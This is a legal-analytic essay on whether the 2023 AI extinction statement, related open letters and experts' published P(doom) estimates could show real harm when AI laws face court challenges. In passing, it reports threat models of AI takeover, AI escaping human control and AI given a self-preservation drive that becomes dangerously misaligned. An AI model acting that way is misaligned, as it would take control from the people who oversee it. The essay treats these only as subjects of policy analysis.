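# Extinction-Risk Statements and Personal Probabilities of AI Catastrophe as Evidence in Legislative Records

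## Personal probabilities, legislative records and why courts look at them

Since 2023, many AI researchers and company heads have warned that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Some signed joint statements, most notably the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. Others have estimated the probability. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI research, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, according to the September 2026 Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. People in the field call such an estimate a P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Speakers differ on what counts as doom and by when it would happen.

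US lawmakers quote both extinction-risk statements and personal probabilities of catastrophe in bills, committee papers, hearings and speeches when they argue for AI laws. Prominent skeptics answer that the risk is close to zero or that such probabilities are meaningless. This disagreement becomes a legal matter when a company challenges an AI law in court, because a judge may require the government to show that the harm it fears is real.

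### Credences and frequencies

If a factory runs 1,000 pumps for a year and 100 of them break, the failure rate is 10%. This figure is a frequency, and anyone who doubts it can count the pumps again. Hinton's figure is a credence, a number stating how likely a person judges something to be. It isn't based on a count, because there is no record of civilizations that built advanced AI and how many of them died out. Statisticians and philosophers also call a credence a personal or subjective probability.

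A credence can be more than a guess, because evidence and argument can change it and the rules of probability constrain it. Someone who gives 10% to extinction through AI this century must give at least 10% to extinction from any cause this century. But the rules require only consistency, so two people who have read the same papers can arrive at 1% and 50% without either making an arithmetic mistake. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be compatible with both numbers, so waiting will not settle the disagreement cleanly. Textbooks often explain credences through bets. A person whose credence in an event is 10% should consider $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. This explanation does not work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the money.

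Some probabilities are based partly on counts and partly on judgment. Engineers can estimate the chance of a rare reactor accident by combining the recorded failure rates of valves and pumps. A P(doom) seldom has even this partial basis, because the intermediate steps (whether AI systems come to outmatch people, and whether they then escape control) have no record from which to calculate a rate.

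A personal probability and a probability based on test data look the same on the page, so readers easily confuse them. Axios explained that a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear a safety alarm. The article compared the effect to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. However, an aircraft maker would normally base such a figure on tests and flight records. A judge who reads "10%" in a committee paper therefore has to ask which kind of number it is before asking whether it is high.

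### What a legislative record contains

A legislative record is the material before a legislature when it acts. The University of Oregon's *Finding and Using Legislative History* lists bill versions, reports, transcripts of testimony, debates and statements. Judges have long read this material to work out what a legislature meant by a statute, and that practice produced a rough ranking of its parts.

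Findings in an enacted statute rank highest among legislative records. A legislative finding is a statement of fact that lawmakers write into a bill to justify it, and it goes through the same votes as the rest of the bill. California's legislature can enact findings without placing them in any of the state's 29 Codes, which are collections of permanent law organized by subject. Courts may give these uncodified findings the same weight as codified ones, according to Capitol Weekly's *Legislative findings and declarations versus intent statements in California legislation*, though some legal opinions give them less.

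A finding in a bill that never passed may have almost none of the standing of an enacted finding, even if the wording is identical, because the legislature never adopted it and only its sponsors vouch for it. Researchers still collect such bills, and a University at Albany guide includes stalled versions among the documents of a legislative history. A vetoed bill is harder to classify because majorities in both chambers approved its wording, but it has no legal force.

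Committee documents rank below enacted text. Congressional committees issue reports on bills. The California equivalent is an analysis, which committees and the full chambers use when they consider a bill. According to a DePaul University guide, reports usually carry the most weight of all the background documents because they are the most detailed and best documented. Georgetown Law Library's *Legislative History Research Guide* also cites the amount of analysis in them. Hearing testimony carries less weight. The risk of prosecution for perjury makes sworn testimony somewhat more reliable, but each witness speaks for one person or organization, and many come to argue for one side.

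Floor speeches rank last among the sources of legislative history. The encyclopedia entry *Legislative History* illustrates why with *North Haven Board of Education v. Bell*, a 1982 Supreme Court case about sex discrimination in school employment. The majority and the dissenters both relied heavily on remarks by the law's sponsor, Senator Birch Bayh, but reached different conclusions.

The source of a statement within a legislative document also matters. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The company argued that the state's real aim was to root out bias, and it quoted a phrase about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases" from a Senate floor analysis. Judge Jesus Bernal was not persuaded. In the parts of his order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California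 AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he traced the phrase to the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and found it neither in any legislator's statements nor in the bill itself. Similarly, a researcher's P(doom) quoted in a committee analysis remains the researcher's own estimate unless the legislature adopts it.

However, this ranking developed as a way to determine what a legislature intended, and Bernal also concerned what California was trying to do. A court may instead read the record to learn whether a danger exists. For that purpose, a careful expert's testimony could well be worth more than an enacted finding that asserts the danger in one sentence without support.

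### How an AI law comes before a judge

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that force a company to speak as well as laws that silence it, so a developer that objects to an AI law has good reason to describe the law as a burden on speech. In California, xAI objected to a requirement to publish information. It went further against Colorado's AI law, arguing that developing a model is itself an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

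A judge who agrees that speech is at stake then chooses a level of scrutiny, which determines how much the government must prove. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes the main levels in *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026). Strict scrutiny, the test for regulation aimed at the content of speech, requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. Intermediate scrutiny, the test for speech regulation not aimed at content, requires an important interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Lawyers dispute whether training or releasing a model is speech at all. If it is not, an ordinary economic regulation needs only a rational basis, and the government needs little evidence to defend it.

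Laws that make companies publish information fit this scheme badly. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what a company must say. They are more lenient toward laws that regulate commercial speech, such as advertising. For those, they use either a version of intermediate scrutiny named after the *Central Hudson* case or the still more lenient *Zauderer* test, which permits the state to require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

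The requirement that a mandated warning be "uncontroversial" could be a problem for laws about AI risk. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket. But courts have struck down cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, reasoning that scientific debate about the danger made the warnings controversial. A law requiring developers to print an extinction warning would probably face the same objection, because experts disagree so widely about the risk.

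Bernal concluded that AB 2013 likely regulates commercial speech and applied the *Central Hudson* test. On 4 March 2026 he refused to block the law while the case continues, though he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The Ninth Circuit heard the company's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The case is about informing consumers, and neither side needs to prove that AI could cause a catastrophe. But California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to make disclosures about risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold think the appeal may shape how courts evaluate other AI transparency laws.

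Under either strict or intermediate scrutiny, the government must show a harm worth preventing. No one is likely to dispute that human survival is an important interest, so the argument will be over whether AI threatens it. The harm must be real and "not merely conjectural", a phrase courts take from the Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) warns that even an interest that is very important in the abstract may not be enough if the government lacks evidence of a concrete harm.

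For many AI laws this task is manageable. Musk is also fighting a Minnesota law against software that turns photographs of people into fake nude images. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) calls the problem a very real harm, and even those who think the state's remedy is unconstitutional need not deny it. Minnesota can point to cases that have already happened, but a state defending a law against extinction has no past instance to show and could not wait for one. It has predictions, and the natural place to look for them is the record its legislators had before them.

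### Facts about the parties and facts about the world

In an ordinary trial, each side presents facts through witnesses and documents, and the other side can cross-examine the witnesses. Courts have much more freedom in how they consider facts about the world at large. The law professor Kenneth Culp Davis coined the terms for these two kinds of facts, adjudicative and legislative. Adjudicative facts are the facts of the particular case, which normally go to a jury. vLex's *§ 44.02 Adjudicative and Legislative Facts* gives the example of a grand theft case, in which the prosecution must prove what the stolen property was worth. Legislative facts, according to official notes quoted in Proskauer's *How Different Judicial Notice Rules Can Change an Outcome*, bear on legal reasoning and lawmaking in general. Despite the name, they need not come from a legislature.

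A dispute over a frontier AI law could involve both adjudicative and legislative facts. Whether a particular company used enough computing power to fall under the statute is an adjudicative fact. Whether models of that size could escape human control, and how likely that is, are legislative facts.

The practical difference is clearest in judicial notice, a judge's acceptance of a fact without proof. Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reprinted in *Article II. Judicial Notice (Rule 201)* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2025), permits notice of an adjudicative fact only if it is beyond reasonable dispute, either because people in the court's area generally know it or because the judge can readily determine it from sources whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question. No P(doom) would meet this standard. But the rule's opening words limit it to adjudicative facts, so it sets no such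 condition for legislative ones.

That gap is deliberate. Minnesota's drafters, like their federal counterparts, chose not to limit judicial notice of legislative facts, and the comment that the Minnesota Legislature publishes with the state's rule gives examples from the state's supreme court. In one case the court took notice of how various kinds of conduct might affect a marriage. In another it relied on the inevitable risk of injury from mass-produced goods when it expanded manufacturers' liability. A judge could not look up either proposition in a reference book. Judges who shape or review a general rule have to assume something about how the world works, and it would be odd if a law's constitutionality depended on which side had hired the better witness.

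Much of this material reaches judges in written briefs, including some from people and groups who are not parties to the case. In July 2026 a safety nonprofit and 28 scholars and civil society groups filed one supporting California in the xAI appeal. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) cites a committee hearing on AB 2013 and three legislative analyses of the bill, along with medical journals, a newspaper report and AI companies' descriptions of their own models. An extinction statement or a published P(doom), including a skeptic's estimate of nearly zero, could reach a court in the same way.

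Putting a personal probability before a judge is therefore fairly easy. Its value to the court depends on two questions that the rules on judicial notice leave open: whether it counts as evidence that a harm is real, and what happens when qualified experts disagree, with one putting the chance of catastrophe at 20% and another near zero.

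## The 2023 statement on extinction risk: what it says and what a signature shows

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." According to its short preamble, people worried about the most severe risks of advanced AI could find it difficult to say so, and the center hoped to open up discussion. The center also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously, so that each of them would know the others did too, but it did not aim to measure the risk.

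The New York Times reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of publication (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). The center gives no running total. The signatories include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Signatories from outside computer science include Congressman Ted Lieu, the philosopher David Chalmers and the musician Grimes.

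The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This check shows that a person agreed to sign, but not how they understood the sentence, which at 22 words leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

### A priority without a probability

The statement recommends what "should be" a priority. It presupposes that AI poses some risk of extinction but doesn't specify how large the risk is, so a lawmaker who wants to base a legislative finding on it has to get the facts from somewhere else. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the statement did not describe the risks, their severity, a remedy or who should provide one. The statement also sets no deadline. The center's own press release went further than the statement, with a headline that put the risk "on Scale with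 Nuclear War". The headline compares the size of the risks, whereas the signers had endorsed only a comparison of priorities.

The words "from AI" are vague too. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), three critics of the statement, thought the phrase implied an autonomous rogue agent and asked about the people who might misuse AI systems. The center itself took a broader view and divided AI's dangers into eight categories. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) mentions AI-designed chemical weapons and personalized disinformation as well as machines that humans can no longer control. DW reported that Bengio has described several routes to disaster, including a malicious user and a badly specified goal. Two signers could therefore endorse the same sentence while fearing different things, such as terrorists using AI or the software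 itself, and a law that addresses one of these dangers might do nothing about the other.

The center deliberately kept the statement vague, and it got an impressive list of signatories partly because they had to agree to very little. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the short text was meant to unite experts who disagreed about specific risks and solutions, and that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made the same point under the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, writing that the more a statement includes, the more likely it is that someone you want will refuse to sign.

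The missing probability matters most for a court, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that a person will call a risk a priority whenever

p × r × L > C

where p is the person's credence in extinction, r is the share of the risk that a serious effort could remove, L is the loss if extinction happens, and C is the cost of the effort. Count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive as the loss, and assume that the effort would remove a tenth of the risk. For someone whose credence is 50%, the effort saves 400 million lives on average. For someone at 1% it saves 8 million. Both have ample reason to sign. Even at 0.01% the figure is 80,000 lives, so a person who considers extinction very unlikely but cheap to guard against could sign as well.

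A signature therefore implies at most that p is greater than C / (r × L), and no one knows what values the signers had in mind for the other three quantities. A refusal to sign is equally hard to interpret. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 50% but believes that nothing can reduce it has no reason to call for an effort to do so. Lazar and colleagues accepted that recent advances had perhaps made a rogue AI more likely to wipe out humanity, but they rejected the statement because they considered other AI risks equally important and much more urgent.

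### What the signers believed

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement and regretted it within days. On 1 June 2023, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had been thinking about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he felt belonged in the same category as AI. He called spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". The Center for AI Safety still listed him as a signatory in 2024.

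Schneier's case shows that signing the statement doesn't prove that a person believes its central claim. One regretful signer out of hundreds doesn't show that the others were insincere, however. Ryan Calo, a law professor who knows many of them, wrote in Undark that he thought most were genuinely concerned about extinction, although he considered the risk low himself. Finding out what a signer thinks requires asking them, as was done with early signers of a different letter, the March 2023 call for a pause in AI development. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for an MIT course, reports interviews with those signers, each of whom approved the account of their views. No comparable record accompanies the names on the extinction statement.

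The signatures are much better evidence that the concern is not fringe. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and that for some industry leaders the statement was a "coming-out" after years of private worry. A company challenging an AI law can no longer credibly argue that the worried experts are a few outsiders, though it can still argue that they are mistaken.

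That falls well short of a consensus. The center was collecting supporters, and nobody can turn 350 names into a percentage of the field without knowing how many people it approached or how many declined. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

The number of experts on the list is also uncertain. The center sorts signers loosely into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and it lists a director of marketing science at Meta among the scientists. Professors of law, medicine and philosophy also signed. Their views on pandemics or ethics may be valuable, but they have no special knowledge of whether an AI system could escape control.

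When California defended its ban on selling violent video games to minors in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), scholars on both sides submitted briefs to the Supreme Court. *Do Violent Video Games Harm Children?* (Pollard Sacks, Bushman and Anderson, 2011) compared the two groups and examined the experts' credentials, according to Ohio State News' *Does video game violence harm teens?* Medical organizations had earlier issued a joint statement that more than 1,000 studies pointed to a causal link between media violence and aggression in some children. The Court nevertheless found the evidence inadequate and struck down the ban. California's case was weaker because much of the research concerned other media. But the 2023 statement, unlike the medical organizations' statement, neither asserts a cause nor points to research, so a court that was unmoved by theirs is unlikely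 to treat the 2023 statement as proof of harm.

### How many independent opinions?

The 2023 signers did not reach their conclusion separately, which makes the long list of names less persuasive. The center first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. The text then reached several major AI labs, where some employees signed. The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023) counted 38 signers from Google DeepMind, around a tenth of the total at the time. More than a dozen signers work at the University of Toronto, where Hinton is an emeritus professor. Colleagues read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so if one of those arguments is wrong, many signers will have made the same mistake.

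Even a modest amount of shared thinking among signers can sharply reduce the value of extra names. If n people each estimate a quantity and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. With 350 people and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten independent people. This figure is only an illustration, because the signers gave no estimates and nobody has measured the correlation among them.

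A signature does not give the signer's reasons, so a judge or a legislator's staff cannot examine them directly. If they could, it would matter less whether signers shared the same reasoning.

### Warnings from people who sell the product

The signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei have a special appeal for a government lawyer because these chief executives conceded a danger in the technology they were building and selling. People rarely say things that damage their own interests unless they believe them. For this reason, Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence says that a court may admit an out-of-court statement from a person who cannot testify if it was so contrary to that person's financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. A judge looking into facts about the world at large need not apply this rule, but its logic is still attractive.

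The statement did not require the AI company leaders who signed it to change their business plans. It names no company or product and asks no one to stop doing anything. Two months earlier, the pause letter had asked AI companies to suspend their most advanced training runs, and, as Time noted, the most powerful people at those companies did not sign it. The Los Angeles Times and Calo also raised the possibility that such warnings help the companies by advertising the power of their products and giving them influence over the rules.

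The chief executives' signatures are therefore weak evidence that the danger is large, although they would still embarrass a company that told a court the concern was frivolous. The signatories include two co-founders of xAI, which has sued California and Colorado over their AI laws. They signed as individuals, however, and a co-founder's personal opinion does not automatically bind the company.

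### Three other letters

The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is longer and more specific than the extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published it on 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Labs and independent experts were to use the pause to develop shared safety protocols. The letter states that AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity" and cites research in support, but it raises the most serious dangers as questions, such as whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and it does not use the word "extinction".

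The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute, and 31,810 in August 2026. The signatures have a weakness as evidence of risk, because a signer had to accept the remedy, a pause, as well as the danger. Hinton was worried enough to leave Google so that he could speak freely, but he did not sign. *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) reports that he thought a pause in America would not stop anyone in China.

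The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The statement mentions "potential human extinction" only in its introductory note, at the end of a list of concerns that begins with people becoming economically obsolete. Hinton and Bengio signed again, and CyberScoop also lists the businessman Richard Branson and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt among the signatories.

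The number of signatures is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 on 22 October 2025. By June 2026 its main website showed 134,015, but in July the statement's own website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The institute checks signatures on its open letters by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review them, so the gap may reflect different ways of counting. A legislator could cite either total to show public support for a ban, but a court could learn little from them about expert opinion because members of the public could sign.

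*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024, has only 13 signers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, including eleven from OpenAI. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter but are not among the 13. The letter mentions human extinction as a possible result of losing control of autonomous AI systems, but it is mainly about secrecy. The signers say that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious various risks are. They also say that the companies have only weak obligations to share any of this with governments, and that confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising the alarm.

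They asked the companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism financially
- to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organization
- to support a culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

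This letter has few signers, but it is the most usable of the four as evidence, at least for a law that requires disclosure or protects whistleblowers, because its signers describe conditions at companies where they have worked. A legislature can request the confidentiality agreements and call the seven named signers to testify under oath, which would produce much stronger evidence than the letter itself. The other six signers are anonymous, so no one can question them. The letter adds little evidence about extinction itself, since the information that might show how large the risk is remains inside the companies.

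## Published probabilities of catastrophe: who said what, about which event, by when

The 2023 statement contains no probability, but several of its signers have published their own. Bengio gave about 20% in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave 70%, and Hendrycks, whose center organized the statement, gave more than 80%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, collects these and similar quotations. The website is for a book that warns of extinction, so the people quoted are more worried than most of their colleagues. AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

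The table lists some of the most widely quoted estimates of 10% or more. It leaves out LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen, who put the risk at or near zero.

| Who | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Condition | Original remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Over 50% on his own impression; 10–20% after weighing others' views | "The existential threat" | None | None | Recorded Q&A, 2024 |
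| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Within 30 years | None | Remarks to the press, December 2024 |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None, though one input covers a decade | Probably no new regulation | Interview, July 2023 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | Interview with Axios, September 2025 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Up to about 20% | End of humanity | None | None | Public remarks, by April 2024 |
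| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 20% | Most people die | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Realistic efforts at prevention | Own post, April 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | 22% | AI takeover | None, but nearly all of it within 10 years of powerful AI | Realistic efforts at prevention | Same post |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Irreversibly damaged future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Realistic efforts at prevention | Same post |
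| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within 10 years | None in his post | Post on X, September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute | About 50% | Everyone dies | None | Someone builds superintelligence | Essay and later post, October 2026 |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | Over 80% | "Doom", undefined | None | None | 2023 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.999999% | Humanity's end, enslavement or similar | None | None | Reply to Musk, by April 2024 |

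Almost all of these people were answering different questions, so a lawmaker or judge has to work out what each expert was estimating before saying that one is more worried than another.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Hubinger, Irving and Musk gave probabilities for the end of humanity, as did Hinton in December 2024. Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a much looser phrase that would also fit a dictatorship armed with AI, even if nobody died. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people use "doom" for literal extinction and others for the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Yampolskiy's near-certainty covers AI enslaving people as well as killing them, according to TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)*.

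Bengio's 20% is his estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* defines such harm to include severe damage to human rights and democracy, as well as the death of a large fraction of humanity. A bill that cited him for a one-in-five chance of extinction would be misquoting him.

Christiano has done the most to separate these outcomes. He led alignment research at OpenAI (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and later headed safety at the US AI Safety Institute. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported two figures he gave on a podcast in the spring of 2023: a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, and a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. The headline used the 50%. Christiano then published a post to clear up the confusion, with separate figures for three overlapping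 events. He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labor obsolete.

- He put an AI takeover at 22%. This consists of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by still smarter systems that AI builds.
- He put the death of most people within ten years of powerful AI at 20%. Takeover accounts for 11% and other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, for the remaining 9%.
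- He put an irreversibly damaged future at 46%. This is the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without one, and 15% for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia.

Christiano's three totals can't be added because each includes the 11% for deadly takeovers. Half of his takeover probability is for worlds in which most people survive at least the first ten years. The 20% for most humans dying isn't strictly about extinction, since he explained that "most" meant more than half of humanity. A supporter of an AI bill could accurately quote him at 46%, and an opponent could accurately quote him at 11%.

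### Deadlines and yearly risk

Many of the estimates have no deadline. Emad Mostaque, who founded the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, said his 50% was for "an undefined time period". Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind put her own chance of dying from AI before 2100 at about 20%. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", as quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*.

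Estimates that do have deadlines can be compared by converting them into a yearly risk. Suppose that the risk is the same every year and call it h. The chance of surviving n years is then (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. If P is the probability of catastrophe over the whole period, the chance of survival is also 1 − P, which gives

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Hubinger's 10% over 10 years implies a constant yearly risk, h, of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. In December 2024, Hinton put the risk at 10% to 20% within three decades, according to the Guardian report quoted in Currier's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024). The upper end, 20% over 30 years, gives 1 − 0.8^(1/30), or about 0.74% a year. This is a lower yearly risk than Hubinger's and amounts to about 7% over ten years.

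Hinton has used other deadlines. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, or about 0.5% a year. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarizes a talk in which he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic outcomes within 20 years, or about 1.1% a year. The low end of his 30-year range is about 0.35% a year. His dated estimates therefore differ about threefold in yearly terms, although part of the difference may arise because "catastrophic outcomes" is a looser event than extinction. The 10% estimate is a good one for a legislature to quote because he offered it as advice to governments.

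If a forecast has no deadline, even a modest yearly risk can add up to near-certainty. At 1.05% a year, the chance of catastrophe passes 99.99% after about 870 years. Yampolskiy doesn't derive his figure this way, but his argument depends on an unlimited future. The Strategist's *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025) reports that he put P(doom) close to 100% at a conference in December 2025, arguing that nobody can "indefinitely control something way smarter than you". He compared the task to building a perpetual safety device that works for every model any company ever makes. Someone could accept that argument and still think that the next ten years are fairly safe.

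Assuming a constant risk is only a way to put figures on the same scale. Most people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of systems much more capable than humans. Hubinger's estimate covers one decade. If the risk continued at the same rate for 30 years, it would reach 27%, but he may well believe that humanity will be much safer after the first ten, and nobody can extend his estimate without knowing what he expects after that.

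### With or without superintelligence, with or without regulation

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He said he was not claiming precision and that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. Later in October he gave the 50% as his estimate if someone creates superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The overall probability is therefore that 50% multiplied by the chance that someone creates it, so people who accept Irving's estimate can still reach different overall probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of superintelligence this century gets 30% for extinction by this route, while someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance gets 5%.

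Bengio's FAQ goes further and breaks the path to catastrophe into steps. He asks his readers to supply four probabilities, which are called a, b, c and d here:

- a is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- b is the chance that, if so, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- c is the chance that, if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself.
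- d is the chance that existing defenses will protect us even then.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

a × [1 − (1 − b)(1 − c)] × (1 − d)

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the two dangerous instructions occurs. The easiest way to calculate it is to subtract the chance that neither occurs from 1.

Bengio left readers to fill in the values. In the July 2023 interview, however, he arrived at 20% from several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI or humans would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. The first corresponds roughly to a and the second to the expression in square brackets. With assumed values of 40% for b and 30% for c, that expression equals 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%. If existing defenses have a 30% chance of working, the total is 0.5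 × 0.58 × 0.7, or about 20%.

A skeptic can now say where they disagree. Someone who accepts every other value but gives superhuman AI within ten years only a 10% chance would get a total of 4%. Another critic could object that the calculation in square brackets assumes malicious and careless instructions are independent of each other. If careless instructions occurred only when malicious ones did too, the value in brackets would fall to 40% and the total to 14%. An opposing expert could test each of these steps in a hearing, but could not do that with only the figure "20%". Bengio warned that filling in the values takes expertise in several fields, not just AI, so a computer scientist's credentials do not cover the whole calculation.

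Bengio and Christiano have both published a figure of 20%, but they make different assumptions about prevention. All four of Bengio's steps assume no relevant regulatory change, so his figure would fall if governments acted. Christiano's figures already allow for the efforts he expects people to make, and would rise if everyone stopped trying. When a reader asked him about this, he guessed that the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build would be about 50%, instead of 15%, if nobody tried to avoid it.

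A state defending an AI law would want to use the estimate that assumes no regulation, because it describes the harm the law is meant to reduce. But the state could not attribute the whole gap between Christiano's 15% and 50% to its law. Much of that gap may come from precautions companies would take anyway, and Christiano said that voluntary measures are hard to distinguish from government regulation.

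*If Anyone Builds It* objects to a single P(doom) for a related reason. It favors several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society, because a person may have a high P(doom) if they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe or if they think it can but won't. An AI law is pointless if prevention is impossible, but it may be what is missing if the world is merely failing to act. Irving leans toward the second view. In an interview that Reed wrote up, he said that slowing AI development might take the agreement of fewer than ten people, including the heads of AI companies and a few national leaders.

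### People who hold two numbers or change them

In the 2024 Q&A, Hinton said he thought the risk was more than 50%. He explained that he doesn't usually give that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10% to 20% takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows. It's reasonable to adjust an estimate when well-informed colleagues disagree, but a committee analysis that lists Hinton's 10% to 20% beside his colleagues' estimates counts their opinions twice, because his figure already reflects them.

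Estimates also go out of date. Hendrycks said in 2023 that his P(doom) had been about 20% two years earlier; by then it was about 80%. Bengio, by contrast, said in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). His research had convinced him that AI can be built without hidden goals.

Bengio is still worried. In an interview from April, reported in 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), he said that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable to him. He now thinks that a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than humans losing control of AI. He gave no new figure to replace his 20% in either interview. A lawmaker who quotes that figure today should give its date, because Bengio has since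 changed his mind about how large the danger is and where most of it comes from.

### September 2026

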